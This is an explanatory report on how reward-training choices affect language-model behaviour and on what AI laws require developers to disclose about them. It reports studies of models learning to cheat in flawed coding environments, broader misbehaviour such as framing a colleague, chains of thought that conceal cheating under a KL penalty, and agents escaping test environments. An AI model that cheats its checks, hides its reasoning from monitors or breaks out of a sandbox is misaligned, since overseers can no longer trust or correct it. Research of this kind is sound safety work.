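### Training environments with flaws

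The experiments on flawed environments measure the behaviour of trained language models, so they are more direct evidence than tests of reward models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reports that models put into four games with deliberate loopholes often learned to exploit them without being told to.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat in coding environments from the company's production training went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers first told the models about flaws in the environments, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to their training. The documents alone did not increase misbehaviour, which suggested that the cheating learned during reinforcement learning was the cause.

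The UK government's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models because outsiders have no access to Anthropic's models or environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used two Olmo 3 models from Ai2 and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. Models earned 4 points for passing a programming task's tests and 1 point for laying out their reasoning correctly. As a control, the researchers ran the same training with the flaws removed.

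All four models learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the flaws, even though it also told the models not to exploit them. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the worst of these runs, the overall rate across the misbehaviour tests was between 4.0% and 6.4%. When the Olmo models learned about the flaws from documents instead, it was between 5.7% and 12.8%. A single test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the increase, with rates from 15% to 65% in those runs.

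The controls weaken the result further. The increase was clear for the larger Olmo model, but less clear for the smaller one because its control also drifted towards misbehaviour. In two models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to cheat from the documents alone. When the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model learned to cheat but misbehaved less than before.

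The wording of the training prompt may also affect what the model learns from cheating. In inoculation prompting, the prompt states that exploiting a flaw is acceptable in this task, so cheating no longer involves disobedience. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites MacDiarmid's paper among the evidence that the technique partly prevents the wider misbehaviour.

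The open-model experiment did not clearly support Anthropic's finding. A reader noticed that the prompt asking the model to cheat had led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour, apparently the opposite result. Golechha and colleagues replied that low rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. The prompt is still worth recording, because the same reward for the same cheat may affect a model's behaviour differently depending on what the developer asked for.

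### The KL penalty and the chain of thought

Golechha and colleagues also compared training with β at 0 and at 0.02 on the larger Olmo model. The model learned to cheat, but with the penalty (β = 0.02) its chain of thought more often failed to match what it did. In these cases, it reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated in its answer.

A possible explanation is that the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. Suppose a model earns 4 points by cheating, whether it first describes the cheat or writes ordinary reasoning about the problem, and that describing the cheat adds 30 to the logarithm that measures drift from the reference model. At β = 0.02 this lowers the reward by 0.6 points, so training favours ordinary reasoning. At β = 0 there is no penalty, so training favours neither. The explanation works only if the model can cheat without first writing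 down how.

A company could truthfully state that no grader saw the chain of thought even though the KL penalty affected what the model wrote there. A disclosure would need to include the penalty's strength and whether it covered the reasoning.

The result is tentative. Golechha's team suggested that cheating without mentioning it may reflect memorisation, which could explain why some models trained with the penalty misbehaved less elsewhere. If so, raising β might make a model misbehave less often but also make it harder to monitor.

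### The length and mix of reinforcement learning

Højmark's team, from OpenAI and the AI evaluator Apollo Research, set out to measure reward-seeking as reinforcement learning continues. Reward-seeking is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect it when the grader rewards what the developer intends, because a reward-seeking model then behaves the same as one that follows the developer's intent.

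The researchers therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The more the copies' behaviour differed, the more it depended on what they believed the grader rewarded.

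The experiment used saved versions from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early version broke the promise in 40% of attempts when the grader supposedly rewarded completion, and in 24% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

To check whether a more capable model simply learns better from the documents, the team also set other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, against each other on coding style. Across 14 coding tests, sensitivity to these other authorities changed comparatively little during training, while sensitivity to the grader rose. Better learning from the documents therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But all the o3 versions came from one run, so the experiment can't separate the effect of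 the amount of reinforcement learning from that of the particular rewards in that run.

The size of the shift towards the grader's supposed preference also depended on the kind of training. In a 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model, training that taught the model to cheat raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Which habits grow during training seems to depend on which ones go along with higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. The researchers tracked internal features at one layer of a model and trained only the later layers, so that the measurements could not shift. Whether a feature rose or fell during training was associated with whether it initially went with higher or lower reward, though the size and course of the change varied. OpenAI's paired comparison for goblins used the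 same kind of association after the fact. The *Trait Hitchhiking* result suggests that a developer could look for it at the start of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a habit more common. The researchers tested it across several training pipelines and models. If it also works in production, developers could report which pressures reinforced a habit, and auditors could check those measurements instead of having to assess an argument.

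The claim that varied training environments encourage reward-seeking is still a prediction. A habit that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them. *Physics of RL* expresses this reasoning as a mathematical model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at first. The argument is plausible, but the model is much simpler than real training, and developers have other good reasons to vary their training.

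The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that a small part of the training mix can have wide effects. OpenAI added a small share of realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model then did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and sycophancy. Results on health improved even when the training included no health or science conversations. A disclosure that listed only the largest sources of reward could therefore omit one that changed the model's general behaviour.

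### From small open models to production

Experiments on open models are especially useful because others can repeat them, but the results have not carried over reliably. The UK team reproduced Anthropic's finding that models learn to cheat, but only partly reproduced the wider misbehaviour. One attempt to reproduce the o3 result also failed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the growth in reward-seeking reported for o3.

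This is weak evidence against the o3 result, because Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, on different tasks, and both differences could matter. It is better evidence against assuming that every model trained on verifiable rewards becomes a reward-seeker. The GPT-OSS results are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had already post-trained those models before the UK team began, and that earlier training may explain why they resisted learning some cheats.

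Christian and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion, and found that the difference between the two families in how they valued "Freedom" and "Love" generally increased with size. The effect of the starting model is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models. Over-optimisation of reward models may matter less than it did in 2022, since companies now also rely on automatic checks and graders. These can also have flaws, but the experiments don't establish that the same formulas apply to them.

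A small experiment can show that a detail can change a model's behaviour, which is enough to justify asking about it. Developers would still have to use their own runs to find a safe value for β or a maximum length of training for a commercial model.

### Ranking the details

The table ranks the details by strength of evidence, strongest first. It gives more weight to effects that several teams found, and to changes in trained language models rather than in reward models.

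| Detail | Best evidence that it matters | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws in training environments | Several teams trained models that learned to cheat | Wider misbehaviour varies greatly between models |
| KL divergence reached, with the amount of preference data | True reward rises and then falls under different training methods | A model stood in for human judgement |
| Content of the preference data, including relabelling | Reversing 1,000 labels raised safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2% | The test covered only a reward model |
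| Starting model of the reward model | Identical data left lasting differences | The tests used one-word answers |
| Length of reinforcement learning | The effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 points in o3 | One run, and no such growth in Olmo 3 |
| Small specialised parts of the mix | A small share of training improved 44 of 53 benchmarks | One company tested its own method |
| Strength and scope of the KL penalty | Reasoning matched behaviour less often with the penalty | A small comparison on open models |
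| Wording of the training prompt | It reduced wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's work | The open-model results are unclear |
| Variety of training environments | A toy model favours reward-seeking | A prediction |

The table omits several details commonly included in disclosure templates: annotators' pay and countries, the wording of their instructions, graders' rubrics and the relative weights of different rewards. These experiments did not vary them separately, so they do not show how much each one affects behaviour. Some are worth recording for other reasons. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is a good reason to record the weights, and pay matters to the annotators whether or not it affects the model.

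Experiments give only indirect support for recording the name of the training algorithm, which Model Cards are supposed to include. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a reader needs to know the algorithm to interpret the KL divergence.

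## What theory says a reward description must contain

Short calculations can fill some gaps left by the experiments, such as the effect of the weights. They show that readers learn very little from an average reward score, a value of β or a list of weights when a developer publishes it alone.

### Scores without a common zero

Adding the same amount to the scores of both sky answers changes no prediction, and the amount can differ from prompt to prompt. Let b(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the answer, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). In the difference between two answers to the same prompt, b(x) cancels:

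r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Every preference dataset, however large, therefore fits r and r′ equally well. Suppose a reward model gives the two sky answers 2.0 and 0.5, and gives two poems 9.0 and 8.9. The poems are not necessarily better than the sky answers, because no annotator compared a poem with a sky answer. One model may have a higher average reward than another only because it trained on more requests for poems.

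*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards lead to the same best model under a KL penalty if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt. The developer can therefore ignore this term, but a reader comparing scores across prompts has to account for it because it shifts every score for a given prompt by the same amount.

The size of the gap between two scores is also partly a convention. Some versions of the Bradley-Terry model divide the gap by a temperature τ, which is higher when people choose less consistently. As *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains, choices alone determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. A gap of 1.5 with τ = 1 and a gap of 15 with τ = 10 both predict that people will choose the higher-scored response 82% of the time. The standard formula sets τ to 1, so careless annotators produce the same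 small gaps as careful annotators with mild preferences.

### A KL penalty without a reward scale

The objective from the first section is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, consider this model:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and putting the result into the objective gives:

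J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so π* is the best possible model. Dividing its probabilities for two answers removes Z(x):

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

A reward gap of 2 with β = 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by e², or about 7.4. A gap of 1 with β = 0.5 has the same effect, so readers need β to interpret Tülu 3's reward of 10.

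The result also depends on the starting odds. If the reference model gives the better answer half the time, multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises the probability of that answer to 88%. If it gives that answer once in a thousand attempts, the same reward and β raise the probability to only about 0.7%.

Rafailov and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to work out a reward from a model. In direct preference optimization, the implied reward gap between two answers is β times the difference in how much training raised each answer's log probability. Anyone with the trained model, the reference model and β can therefore compute the gap for any two answers to the same prompt. This partly addresses the concern that direct preference optimization leaves no reward model to inspect, if the developer releases the reference model. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the calculation is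 exact only if training reached the optimum.

Some algorithms change what β means. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used for reasoning models, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Doubling every reward has no effect, because it also doubles the standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that GRPO's end result does not follow the exponential formula above.

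The division also changes which prompts count most. If a model passes a test with probability p, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.1 for one it solves 1% of the time. In large groups, a given improvement in the pass rate therefore counts about five times as much on the harder task. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes the result as optimising a rescaled probability of success. Two developers with the same tests and the same β could still weight easy and hard tasks differently if only one of them uses this division.

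### Weights without spreads

A hypothetical assistant is trained on the total reward R = 0.7P + 0.3U, where P is the score from a preference reward model and U is a user-feedback signal. Across different answers to one prompt, P has a standard deviation of 0.2 and U has a standard deviation of 1.0.

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so a signal matters only as far as it distinguishes between them. If the signals are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

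Var(R) = (0.7 × 0.2)² + (0.3 × 1.0)² = 0.0196 + 0.09 = 0.1096

User feedback accounts for about 82% of the variation in total reward (0.09 of 0.1096), although the developer could truthfully report that it has less than half the weight of the preference model. OpenAI's GPT-4o update may be a real case of such a shift in influence, but the company did not publish the spreads that would confirm it.

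*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each signal's scores and the training signal under GRPO. In the invented assistant, the correlation is 0.91 for user feedback and 0.42 for the preference model. Such a gap can lead a model to improve on one signal at the expense of another. The researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, rewarding it with the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one English paraphrase scored 0.99 for readability in Japanese. When the researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation, both scores improved slightly.

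If the two signals have correlation ρ, the variance of the total reward includes a shared term, 2ρ × 0.14 × 0.30. At ρ = 0.5, this term is 28% of the variance and can't be attributed to either signal alone. When ρ is below about −0.47, answers that the preference model scores higher tend to get a lower total reward, even though that model has a weight of 0.7.

Rewards often overlap. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) publishes a coding reward with seven weighted parts, including a weight of 0.60 for passing all the tests. A program that passes must also have valid syntax (0.05), compile (0.05) and run (0.25). Going from a syntax error to a full pass therefore adds at least 0.95 to the reward, compared with the 0.60 listed for passing.

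**Normalisation.** If the developer divides each signal by its own standard deviation before applying the weights, the variance of the weighted sum becomes 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and user feedback supplies only 16% of it. Normalising after adding the signals, as GRPO does, leaves user feedback's share at 82%. The order of these two steps changes which signal dominates, even though the published weights stay the same.

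Signals with equal weights can have unequal influence even when each is normalised separately. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that a signal's influence is then proportional to how often it gives different scores to answers to the same prompt. A safety check that does this on one prompt in twenty has a tenth of the influence of an equally weighted correctness check that does it on ten in twenty.

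Correcting for overlap between rewards can reverse the effect of one of them. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that removes the correlation between rewards before weighting them. In a mathematics task, the rewards for correctness (weight 1.0) and formatting (weight 0.3) were nearly identical. The correction gave formatting a negative effective weight, and the average formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A developer using this method could have truthfully reported a positive weight for formatting while training the model to format its answers badly.

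**Prompt-dependent weights.** Some reward models have no fixed weights to report. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained one with 19 objectives and a small network that sets their weights for each prompt. The network is meant to weight safety heavily for dangerous prompts and much less for mathematics problems. If the invented assistant's preference model had a weight of 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.45 on the rest, the average would still be 0.7, but user feedback would supply about 6% of the variation on the first half and 97% on the second.

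A reward's influence depends on how easy it is to earn as well as on its variance. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct, a condition that a list of weights would not include, had a much larger effect. With separate normalisation, it raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

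The spread of a reward also changes during training. In a run on a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps. Once every answer to a prompt earns that reward, it has no spread and no influence for that prompt. A developer would therefore need to measure spreads at several points in training.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

Even a complete reward formula does not correspond to a single pattern of behaviour, or the reverse. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a developer can change the reward for every step of a task without changing which behaviour is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the rule in this form:

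R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here an action a takes the system from state s to state s′, Φ is any score for how promising a state is (zero at the end of the task), and γ is the discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 1 and a coding agent passes through states with Φ equal to 0, 3, 8 and finally 0. The additions are +3, +5 and −8, which sum to zero. They also sum to zero on any other route from the same start, so the best behaviour stays the same. If the developer forgot the final subtraction, the agent would keep 8 points for getting close, and the best behaviour could change. The phrase "rewards for progress" could describe either design.

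This ambiguity mainly affects outsiders, who would have to infer the reward from behaviour, while the developer can read it in the code. The theorem therefore supports disclosure, because no amount of testing can recover a reward that behaviour does not determine.

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity about the reward is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result, but this can stop being true when a developer reuses a learned reward in a different environment. They prove that, for some kinds of training data, two rewards can be equivalent in one environment and differ without limit in another where actions have different consequences. The proof assumes an idealised setting in which the reward can depend on the state that follows an action, but it is still a good reason to record where a reward model was trained as well as where it was used.

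### What the model learns from a reward

A trained model can also pursue something other than what its reward measured. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in new situations but use them for the wrong goal. For example, an agent might still avoid obstacles but go to the wrong place. This can happen when a feature of the environment predicts reward during training but not afterwards. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition beyond reinforcement learning. The reward can be correct in these cases, so checking it for errors would not reveal the problem.

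Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that developers should not think of reward as a goal at all. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not include any thought of reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. On this view, a reward disclosure records what shaped the model, and readers should not treat it as a list of the model's aims.

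Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. Its prediction that models will not mainly seek reward itself is less secure than its account of how reward works. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner cites an experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he also withdraws one of his original arguments, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts. A reader replied that models such as o3 seem drawn to completing the task as scored, which is closer to the reward than to what people intended. The later o3 experiment, in which behaviour came to depend heavily on what the model believed its grader rewarded, supports that reply but does not show that the model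 valued the reward for its own sake.

A reward description is still useful. Training favours habits that went along with reward, so a description rules out some explanations of a behaviour and makes others more likely. It also helps testers design situations in which competing explanations predict different behaviour. In the maze, for example, they would put a red object somewhere other than the goal.

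If testers of the invented assistant knew that user feedback supplied 82% of the variation, they would start with cases where the user is confidently wrong, because pleasing the user then conflicts with answering correctly. If they knew its share was only 16%, they would first look for answers that the preference model overrates. The description can't establish what the model learned, but it would help testers with limited time choose which experiment to run first.

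### Quantities that belong together

The calculations imply that a developer should report certain quantities together, whatever form the disclosure takes.

| Quantity | What readers need alongside it |
|---|---|
| Reward score | Scores of other answers to the same prompt from the same reward model |
| β | The typical reward gap between answers, the reference model, and how the algorithm normalises rewards |
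| Weight of a signal | The spread of every signal within a prompt, and the correlations between signals |
| Normalisation | Whether it comes before or after adding the signals, and how often each signal distinguishes between answers |
| Variable weights or conditions | The rule, and the resulting influence on each main type of prompt |
| Reward formula | The tasks and environments where it applied, and features that went along with reward there |
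| Any measured spread or correlation | The stage of training at which the developer measured it |

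## What the law requires developers to record

The main AI laws of the European Union, the United States and China do not mention reward weights, their spreads or β. The closest wording is in the EU's AI Act, which requires documentation of what a model is "designed to optimise for".

The Act calls foundation models "general-purpose AI models" and the companies that put them on the EU market "providers". Providers must keep technical documentation for these models and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain.

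A voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to comply. Under its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to write the documentation and keep it up to date. Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories record this information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. In the field on the training process, they describe the main stages, the techniques, the key design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". The recommended length of this description is 400 words.

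The phrase could refer to the quantity that training maximises or to the developer's purpose, and the Form's sample answer uses both senses. For pretraining, it gives the actual objective, which is to predict the next word using the cross-entropy loss. For post-training, it gives a purpose, which is to align the model with human values and make it more useful through ten passes over a dataset of human preferences. A reader can't tell whether the developer fitted a reward model or used direct preference optimization, and the answer includes no mention of a KL penalty.

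The same field covers "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". These could include β and the reward weights, or they could be limited to settings such as the learning rate.

Several other fields touch on reward training.

| Field | Recommended answer | What a provider could still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for key design choices | 200 words | Which reward failures it expected |
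| How it obtained and selected data, including annotation methods | 300 words | Annotators' instructions and how it treated disagreement |
| Where the data came from | Tick-boxes, including user data and synthetic data | Whether any of the data served as reward |
| Size of the training data | One figure | How much of it was preference data |
| Computation used for training | One figure | The share used for reinforcement learning |

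The omission in the last row matters because Redwood Research needed the missing number to judge how much harm OpenAI's exposed reasoning could have done. The AI Office can obtain the total computation to two significant figures, but the Form doesn't divide it by stage.

The Form also has no field for known reward hacking or for what each grader can read. Anthropic's faulty login tasks were an accident, not a design choice, so a provider could arguably complete the Form accurately without mentioning such a fault. The Form has a version number and a date but no changelog.

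The AI Office and national authorities may see the training fields only after the AI Office sends a request stating its legal basis and purpose. Each request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. The Act's rules on confidentiality and trade secrets protect the answers.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. To qualify for the exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, but they don't have to publish its rewards. The provider of a smaller open model can therefore release it without telling the AI Office what its training rewarded.

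### Models with systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. For these models, a second part of Annex XI also requires a detailed description of adversarial testing and of model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning. This is the Act's most direct reference to the training stages that use rewards. The Act does not define alignment, so a provider has to decide whether a reward for passing unit tests belongs in this description.

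The Code deals with this part of the Annex in its safety chapter, where signatories document their evaluations and safety measures. Under that approach, signatories would probably have to document a penalty for cheating, because its purpose is safety, but they might not have to document the reward that makes cheating worthwhile.

Signatories also send the AI Office a Model Report when they release such a model, without waiting for a request. The report outlines the training method and specifies how the company intends the model to behave. The AI Office therefore receives a fairly full statement of the intended behavior but only a general account of how training implements it. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish much of that statement in the Model Spec and the constitution, respectively.

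### Customers and high-risk systems

Companies that build products on someone else's model receive less information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what the provider must tell them, including the model's intended tasks, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the type and source of its training data. The list does not include training objectives. A company building a tutoring app could learn that the training data included user data, but the provider would not have to disclose that users' approval had served as a reward.

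This could cause difficulty for companies whose products count as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. The documentation that Annex IV of the Act lists for high-risk systems also covers what the system is designed to optimise for and how data was labelled, and it refers to datasheets describing the training methods and data. A company using another developer's model would have to document what its own system is designed to optimise for, but would have no right under Annex XII to learn the same about the model.

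A national authority checking the product could ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information. The European Commission's Form gives this situation as a reason for such requests. The authority could then know more about the model's training than the company responsible for the product.

### The public summary of training data

Every provider, including providers of open models, must also publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies to all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. It therefore covers human preference data and user feedback, but the required detail depends on where the data came from.

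Providers describe preference data they commissioned under "other sources of data", a section whose examples include datasets labelled by people and "human generated data through reinforcement learning". The description is a narrative of any length, and it doesn't have to include the annotators' instructions, the number of comparisons or how the provider used them.

If the provider obtained preference data from another company, it has to name the dataset only if its use of that source is publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. If it licensed the data commercially from the rights holder, it only has to tick a box for the type of content, such as text.

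Public preference datasets are also likely to go unnamed. Providers must list a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that they used. If a provider trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons, with 1,000 tokens in each pair of answers, has 100 million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. The provider could omit such a dataset even if it determined most of the reward model's preferences.

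The user data section has one yes-or-no question about interactions with the provider's AI models and another about interactions with its other products. A provider that trained only on the text of users' prompts would give the same answer as one that used thumbs-up votes as a reward. If OpenAI had published a summary before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, adding the votes to training might not have changed its answer.

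Providers must update the summary when they train a model further on data that changes the summary's content. Updates are due every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A provider that only changed the weight of an existing reward would have no new data to report.

The wording is least clear for AI feedback. The section on synthetic data covers training on another model's outputs, such as AI feedback through reinforcement learning, but excludes AI models used to clean or enrich data. A language model that picks the better of two existing answers could be providing feedback, which the provider must report, or labeling a dataset, which might count as enrichment. If it is feedback, the provider must name the model when that model is on the market. The provider does not have to disclose the principles or rubric behind the model's choices.

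These limits are partly deliberate. The summary is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights, and the European Commission chose to keep confidential exactly how companies curate data and train their models. The template also excludes the exact mix of data and offers only three broad size ranges for text.

### What the EU can enforce in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents and access to models, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, generally have until August 2027 to comply.

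The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not change these duties, but it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, along with Annex IV. Those rules will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, from 2 December 2027, and to systems built into certain regulated products from 2 August 2028.

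Companies were slow even to publish the required summary. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published one. The researchers assessed five summaries from other developers, and four passed. The best was for Apertus, an open Swiss model, so a small team can evidently write a good summary.

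The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other covered copyright and missing training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Neither description mentions training objectives.

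Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen says about ten companies received requests on safety and about twenty on copyright and data. Mondaq reports more than thirty for copyright and data alone, but that figure may cover both groups.

Later questions have come closer to reward training. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. One possible cause of that difficulty is rewards that depend on the chain of thought, so a full answer would include what the graders could read, which is not in the Form.

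The Commission also plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. In the incidents, AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. As with Anthropic's login tasks, an investigator would want to know whether any training environment had rewarded similar break-ins.

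The Commission can evaluate a model as well as examine documents about it. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the evaluation procedure, which has been in force since 10 August 2026 and covers technical access, independent experts and the protection of confidential information. The Act allows the Commission to request source code for an evaluation but doesn't specify whether this includes the code that calculated rewards during training.

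Such checks matter because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. An open letter that Uuk summarises points this out and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### State and federal rules in the United States

The US law closest to reward disclosure is California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI for the public to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the twelve items the summary must include, among them the types of labels in the data, how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, the purpose of any cleaning or processing, whether the developer generated synthetic data, and when it first used each dataset.

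The item on purpose goes further than the EU's public template because it connects the data to an aim. For a preference dataset, a developer might write that the data contains comparisons labelled with the annotator's choice and helps make the assistant more useful. That would probably be enough, since the law does not define how detailed a high-level summary must be. The twelve items do not include reward formulas, graders' rubrics or unit tests. The law also sets no penalty of its own.

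California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. They can do both without describing any rewards. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. So if a company's framework relied on readable chains of thought, falsely claiming that no grader had seen them could have legal consequences.

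New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incidents, not on what a model was trained to do. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Federal rules add little. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, the government asks companies to submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, but participation is voluntary. This testing could show how a model behaves without revealing what its training rewarded. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators have called for a statutory framework.

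The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, began preliminary work in 2025 on a standard for documenting datasets and models. Even a voluntary standard could give companies and auditors common fields for recording rewards, if the final version includes them.

### China's rules on labelling

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, are more specific about annotators' instructions. Providers that label data during development must write clear, specific and workable labelling rules. They must also train annotators, assess the quality of their labels and check samples for accuracy. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

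Regulators may require a provider to explain its labelling rules, how its algorithms work, and the source, scale and type of its training data. Officials who learn trade secrets this way must keep them confidential. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, regulators can suspend its service.

A Chinese official could therefore ask directly for the instructions behind a preference dataset, while the EU's Form refers only to annotation methods and resources. But the Measures don't mention reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether a language model that grades answers is labelling data, or whether its rubric would count as labelling rules.

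A national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The letters "GB/T" mark it as recommended rather than mandatory.

### The duties compared

| Law or document | Who can see it | Detail about reward training | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request | General description of what the model is designed to optimise for | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
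| EU additions for systemic risk | AI Office, on request | Detailed description of alignment and fine-tuning | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| Model Report under the voluntary Code | AI Office, at release | Outline of training and a behaviour specification | August 2025, for signatories |
| EU information for customers | Companies building on the model | Type and source of data, but no objectives | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
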